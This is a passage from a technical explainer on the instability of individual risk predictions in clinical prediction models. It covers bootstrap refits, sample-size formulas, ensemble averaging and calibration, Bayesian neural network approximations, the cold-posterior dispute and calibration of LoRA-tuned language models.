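| 752 (53) | 7 and 20 of pure noise | Lasso | 0.029 | 0.3: 0.1 to 0.6 |
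| 752 (53) | 7 | Random forest, default settings | 0.047 | 0.1: 0 to 0.5 |
| 752 (53) | 7 | Random forest, shallow trees | 0.019 | – |
| 752 (53) | 7 | The same, recalibrated on 300 of the 752 | 0.045 | – |

For the three unpenalised regressions, the earlier variance approximation, k/n times p(1 − p), gives almost the same average shifts. With a 7% death rate and normal errors, it predicts 0.003, 0.033 and 0.039. An average shift of 0.03 is large when the average risk is 0.07. The forest's default settings let trees grow until a leaf may hold a single patient, and the raw frequency in such a leaf can only be 0 or 1. Recalibration more than doubled the shallow forest's shift because it left only 452 patients for growing the trees and 300 for estimating the correction.

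The usual performance measures change little even when individual predictions vary this much. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, fitted a lasso with eight predictors to 500 of the same patients. For a patient with an original predicted risk of 0.2, the refitted predictions ranged from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for models based on all 40,830 patients. In 95% of the refits, the probability that a patient who died had a higher prediction than one who survived was between 0.77 and 0.82. If doctors treated patients with a predicted risk of at least 0.1, some patients with an original prediction of 0.2 had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model. Riley and colleagues accept that such a model can still benefit patients as a group, and that a wide range is harmless when all of it lies far from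 any threshold.

#### Choices that a larger sample does not settle

The bootstrap keeps the method and the population fixed, but Barreñada and colleagues varied both in their study of ovarian tumours. They combined 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining or completing the data and 3 choices of hospital for the training patients, for a total of 594 scenarios. They trained 100 models in each scenario, applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients, and then repeated this with larger samples.

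When the scenario was fixed and only the training sample changed, the middle 95% of a patient's probability estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. Across all the scenarios together, the average span was still 0.39 with 10,000 patients, and one patient's span was 0.99. At a threshold of 0.1 for surgery, 11% of the models trained on 10,000 patients disagreed with the majority about a typical patient, compared with 12% of those trained on 400.

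These figures include disagreement between models that estimate different probabilities. A model trained on patients from Rome estimates the cancer rate among such patients in Rome, which may differ from the rate in Leuven, so two models can disagree and both be right. The 33 ways of building the model, however, all estimate the same p(x). If their estimates for a patient still differ with plenty of data, at most one of them is right and the others are biased. Barreñada and colleagues generated their large samples from 1,022 real patients. The spans are wider than they would be for a rare disease because they chose a common outcome (37% of the tumours were malignant).

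#### Stable but wrong

A method's estimates can also vary little from sample to sample and still be far from the truth. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, used synthetic records that closely resemble real records of women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and generated the outcomes from a known formula with nine predictors. They refitted each method 1,000 times. The table shows the average width of the 95% range of a woman's estimates and the average absolute distance between those estimates and her true risk.

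| Method | Width, 75 women | Error, 75 women | Width, 456 women | Error, 456 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.051 |
| Ridge, penalty by cross-validation | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.048 |
| Ridge, Bayesian | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.050 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.090 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.112 |
| Boosted deep trees | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

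With 456 women, the shallow forest had the most stable estimates in the table but nearly twice the error of logistic regression. If normal sampling error were the only source of error, the forest's width of 0.21 would correspond to an average error of 0.043, so more than half of its 0.090 must come from bias. The same calculation for logistic regression gives 0.051, which accounts for all of its error. This is partly a result of the design, because the true risks came from a logistic formula that the regressions could reproduce exactly.

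The ridge prior cut the error by about a quarter with 75 women but barely reduced it with 456. The two versions of ridge had the same error with 75 women, but the Bayesian version had the better average calibration slope, 1.27 compared with 1.80. Both were underconfident on average, and both varied greatly between samples.

### Sample-size criteria

For decades the usual advice was to have at least ten events for each predictor. In *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, the abstracts of a 2018 symposium, Richard Riley and five co-authors criticised such rules of thumb and proposed a formula based on the shrinkage that a model would need. It became one of three criteria that medical researchers now use. The first requires a precise estimate of the overall risk, for example to within 0.05, which takes 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or 385 patients, when the risk is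 one half. The second limits overfitting by requiring an expected calibration slope of at least 0.9. The third limits the difference between the model's fit in the training sample and its expected fit in new patients. A study needs at least the largest of the three sample sizes.

The second criterion usually decides. Adding p useless predictors to a logistic regression improves its fit to the training sample by chance. On the usual scale, the likelihood-ratio statistic Δχ² (twice the gain in log-likelihood), the improvement averages p. If the whole model achieves Δχ², roughly p of that is noise, and the slope is about

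$$S \approx 1 - \frac{p}{\Delta\chi^2}.$$

A measure of explained variation, the Cox–Snell R², is defined so that Δχ² = −n log(1 − R²) for the R² in the training sample. That R² is too high by a factor of about 1/S. Substituting R²/S for it and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\log(1-R^2/S)}.$$

*Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* studies coronary artery disease with a model that combines clinical and genetic predictors. The model has 32 parameters and an assumed R² of 0.15. With S = 0.9, the formula gives 32/(0.1 × 0.182), or 1,756 patients, and the study had 2,067.

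*Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of the studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

Meeting the criteria does not guarantee a good model, because they concern the average over samples. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* shows this in simulations at a 10% event rate. When the sample was just large enough for a typical slope of 0.9, a model with 12 predictors had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 in about 73% of samples, but a model with four predictors did so in only 54%. The formula gives a smaller sample size when there are fewer predictors, so the slope varies more from one sample to the next. Raising the 54% to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients. With 18 or more predictors, the sample size needed for a typical slope of 0.9 was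 similar to the one needed for an 80% chance of a slope in that range.

The paper also tests whether shrinkage reduces the number of patients needed. Although the estimated shrinkage factor is noisy, applying it usually raised the chance of an acceptable slope. With six predictors and a sample size chosen to give a typical slope of 0.9, the chance rose only from 60% to 65%. With ten, shrinkage lowered the number of patients needed for an 80% chance from 2,460 to about 2,000. The paper recommends choosing the sample size as if shrinkage would not be used, then applying shrinkage except in very small models. According to the paper, the formula gives too small a sample when the predictors are strong. If a random patient with the event has a higher prediction than one without it 90% of the time, the required sample is about twice what the formula gives.

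Estimating individual risks precisely takes far more data. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, with three yes-or-no predictors. The three criteria require 453 people. With that sample, the expected 95% interval for a person's risk is 0.08 wide on average, but it runs from 0.28 to 0.70 for people with all three risk factors, who make up about 2% of the total. Because the variance of the estimated log-odds is proportional to 1/n, the paper can calculate the sample size that makes every interval at most 0.1 wide, which is 9,126 people, about twenty times as many.

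Whether anyone needs that precision depends on the decision. Doctors might start preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, and the whole interval from 0.28 to 0.70 is above that threshold. Riley and colleagues conclude that 453 people would be enough for this threshold, and about 1,224 for a threshold of 20%.

### Why averaging helps

Refitting measures the variance, and averaging the refitted models reduces it. Let f₁ to f_M be the predictions of M models for one case and let a be their average. Writing f_m − p as (f_m − a) + (a − p) and proceeding as in the bias–variance split gives

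$$\underbrace{(a-p)^2}_{\text{error of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(f_m-p)^2}_{\text{mean error of the members}} - \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(f_m-a)^2}_{\text{their spread}}.$$

If five models have a mean squared error of 0.020 and their predictions have a variance of 0.006 around their average, that average has a squared error of 0.014. The average's squared error can never be higher than the mean of its members' squared errors, although it can be higher than the best member's.

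The same algebra holds with the outcome Y in place of p, so the averaged prediction has a Brier score lower than the members' mean Brier score by exactly their spread. A researcher can compute the spread without labels, so she knows how much squared error averaging removes before seeing any outcomes, but not how much remains. The spread is also a lower bound on the members' mean squared error. If several methods that estimate the same p(x) give a patient widely scattered risks, their mean squared error is at least as large as that spread.

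The gain levels off quickly. Suppose that each model has a squared bias of 0.010 and a variance of 0.010, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.25 because both learned from the same data. The variance of the average is then

$$0.010\left(0.25 + \frac{0.75}{M}\right).$$

With five models the variance is 0.004, and adding the bias gives the 0.014 of the example. With infinitely many models the total is still 0.0125, because averaging removes only the variance that the models do not share and none of their common bias. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) also notes that aggregating bootstrapped models lowers the variance of individual predictions. A random forest is already such an average, yet the deep forest in the pre-eclampsia simulation was less stable than any of the regressions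 at 456 women.

#### Underconfident averages

Averaging also changes calibration. If a member is calibrated, the outcome averages f_m among the cases to which it gives f_m, so E[f_m Y] = E[f_m²]. Averaging this over the members and applying the identity for the spread gives E[aY] = E[a²] + S, where S is the spread averaged over cases. All the members have the same mean prediction, the overall class rate, and subtracting its square from both sides leaves Cov(a, Y) = Var(a) + S. The slope of the outcome on the averaged prediction is therefore

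$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)} = 1 + \frac{S}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}.$$

The slope is above 1 whenever calibrated members disagree, so their average is underconfident. In the earlier example of averaging the exact classifier with one that always answers 0.4, S and Var(a) are both 0.0125 and the slope is 2. Calibrated members disagree because some use information that others don't, and the average gives that information too little weight.

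Overconfident members have a slope below 1, which averaging multiplies by the same factor. If each has a slope of 0.8 and S is a quarter of Var(a), the average has a slope of exactly 1. Averaging therefore tends to improve the calibration of overconfident models and worsen that of calibrated ones. A modeller who wants to both average and recalibrate should average first, as Rahaman and Thiery concluded for neural networks in 2021.

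#### Bootstrap averages and posterior means

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting the mean of a patient's uncertainty distribution instead of the plug-in prediction. Its example is a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk were 0.05 or more. His plug-in prediction is 0.051, but the mean over bootstrap models is 0.047, so he would decide against the biopsy.

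Averaging over a normal posterior would have moved the man's risk the other way, towards 0.5. Half of the bootstrap models put his risk below 0.043, so they were not centred on the original model. This is probably because refitting repeats the overfitting. Each refitted model exaggerates the patterns in the original sample, just as the original model exaggerated those in the population, and pushes low risks lower still. A bootstrap average can therefore add to the overfitting that a posterior mean under a sensible prior corrects for. Riley and colleagues call the bootstrap distribution more accurate, but the man's true risk is unknown, so the example cannot show which estimate is closer to it.

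### Approximating the posterior of a neural network

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and averages its predictions over the posterior. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, so every practical method only approximates this average.

The simplest method is a **deep ensemble**, in which the modeller trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. The networks reach different solutions because the training problem has many good ones. A deep ensemble has no explicit prior, and whether it counts as Bayesian is disputed.

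The **Laplace approximation** puts a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network. The covariance comes from the curvature of the log-posterior, as it does for logistic regression. A network with a million weights has a curvature matrix with a trillion entries, so modellers simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer.

**Variational inference** approximates the posterior with a simple distribution, usually an independent normal for each weight, and trains its parameters to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The training objective is the expected log-likelihood of the data minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the approximation from the prior. Assuming independence makes the approximation too narrow when the weights are correlated in the posterior. If the true posterior of two weights is normal with a correlation of 0.9, the best independent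 approximation gives each weight 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its correct variance.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** draws samples from the posterior by simulating a particle that moves through the space of weights. The distribution of its samples converges to the posterior, but each step needs several passes through all the data.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. On image datasets, averaging about five networks gave better log loss than dropout, a then-popular approximation that required little computation. Training every network on the full data worked better than training each on a bootstrap sample, because each sample contained only 63% of the distinct cases. Random initialization alone made the networks' predictions differ enough for averaging to help.

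In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared the main methods on data that differed from the training data, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling fitted to clean images did well on clean images but did worse than other methods on corrupted ones. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were generally enough. Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that one larger network could often match an ensemble of small ones on the same tests, so the benefit may not require disagreement between members.

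### The dispute over cold posteriors

If the prior and the likelihood are right, no other predictions have a better expected score than those of the exact posterior. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that this failed for neural networks. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T and sampled from the result. A value of T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior, and a "cold" posterior with T = 0.1 counts each case, and the prior, ten times. On a collection of small photographs and a collection of film reviews, the true posterior predicted worse than ordinary training, and posteriors with T far below 1 predicted better than both. (The repairs for wrong models described earlier do the reverse and usually give the data less weight.)

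Poor sampling was one possible explanation for the cold-posterior effect. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues largely removed that concern by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of realistic design, using hundreds of specialised chips. At T = 1 the sampled posterior predicted better than standard training and deep ensembles on ordinary test data, and cooling was unnecessary. The effect appeared mainly with data augmentation, which adds flipped or shifted copies of the training images. These copies are not independent cases, so the usual likelihood does not describe them. However, the posterior predicted worse on corrupted images than standard training did, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to express uncertainty.

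Another explanation, which Aitchison proposed in 2021, is that the makers of image collections often keep only pictures on which several annotators agree. Suppose three annotators each independently call a certain kind of picture a cat with probability 0.8 and a dog otherwise. All three say "cat" 51.2% of the time and "dog" 0.8% of the time, so among the pictures kept, p(x) is 0.985, not 0.8. Each label represents three agreeing votes, and a likelihood that counts it once gives it too little weight. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2022 that the standard likelihood has no setting for how noisy the labels are, and found that a likelihood that models the noise explicitly worked as well as cooling or better. On this evidence, the effect came mostly from wrong assumptions about the labels, not from a failure of posterior averaging.

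### Language models fine-tuned on small data sets

The same methods are now applied to large language models. A developer who adapts such a model to a new task often has only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and the adapted model tends to become overconfident. The usual technique, LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. If one thin matrix has nine columns and the other has nine rows, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix needs only about 74,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, which makes the posterior much easier to approximate.

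*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with random ones and learns their distribution by a form of variational inference. It averages its predictions over a few draws, usually four. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA, and prediction with four draws takes about 2.8 times as long. The paper reports a reduction in ECE of up to 84% and covers models with 7 to 30 billion parameters.

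The 84% figure is for one data set and the smallest model, Llama-2-7B. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on six multiple-choice data sets.

| Method | WinoGrande, small | ARC, hard | ARC, easy | WinoGrande, medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 30.8 | 26.1 | 8.9 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 7.4 |
| Average of training checkpoints | 25.2 | 26.1 | 8.9 | 22.8 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
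| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Laplace approximation | 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| BLoB (variational) | 9.4 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Bayesian-LoRA reduced the ECE of ordinary LoRA by 40% to 88%. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on both ARC collections, and the Laplace approximation did on four of the six collections. Averaged over the collections, the ECE is close to 5 points for all three Bayesian methods, 6.4 for temperature scaling and 18 for ordinary LoRA. Temperature scaling therefore achieves most of the improvement over ordinary LoRA without a posterior. On mathematics problems, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the ECE by 52% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 29% for a 30-billion-parameter model, and it beat both temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation.

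The log loss raises doubts about the baseline. On the small WinoGrande collection, ordinary LoRA scored 2.75, whereas giving each question's two possible answers a probability of one half scores 0.69. Lin and colleagues stopped training every method at its lowest log loss on validation data, which should have prevented so poor a result. Large percentage gains are easy to achieve over such a weak baseline. Bayesian-LoRA scored 0.79, also worse than assigning equal probabilities, although its ECE was the lowest in the column. It chose the right answer 70.9% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated classifier with that accuracy cannot have a log loss above 0.60. A few very confident mistakes, which barely affect the ECE, could explain the difference.

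One check suggests that the posterior contributes to the improvement in calibration. When Lin and colleagues shrank it almost to a point, the ECE on OpenBookQA was 9.8, the same as for ordinary LoRA, compared with 5.7 for the full method. Bayesian-LoRA also did best when models tuned on OpenBookQA were tested on law questions, with an ECE of 16.5, compared with 22.7 for temperature scaling, 23.9 for the Laplace approximation and 35.2 for ordinary LoRA. On engineering questions, however, temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation did better than Bayesian-LoRA. These results broadly agree with what Ovadia and colleagues found for images.

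Lin and colleagues leave ensembles of separately fine-tuned models out of their accuracy and calibration results. They list them only in a table of training time and memory, where an ensemble takes three times as much of each as one model. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph had reported in 2023 that averaging several LoRA models improved both accuracy and calibration, so researchers still need to show that a method using less time and memory can match such ensembles.

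Another Bayesian approach skips training the final classifier. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, passed images, texts and recordings through pretrained networks and gave the outputs to TabPFN, the network trained on simulated tables to approximate posterior means. Over 22,820 comparisons on 14 data sets, TabPFN had the best average rank among nine classifiers on both ECE and log loss. In a typical setting, its log loss was 48% to 62% below the average of the other eight. Its accuracy was better mainly with at least 50 labelled examples per class and at most 32 features. Replacing the trained final layer of a fine-tuned network with TabPFN also improved calibration. The main comparison did not apply temperature scaling to the other classifiers, and this simple correction might close part of the gap.

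None of these experiments on networks measures the distance from the true probabilities. ECE omits the grouping loss, which differences in log loss include, so the two measures can disagree. On the hard ARC questions, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA (4.6 against 9.2) but a higher log loss (0.90 against 0.77). The estimates of Bayesian-LoRA were therefore closer to the true probabilities by about 0.13 in Kullback–Leibler divergence.
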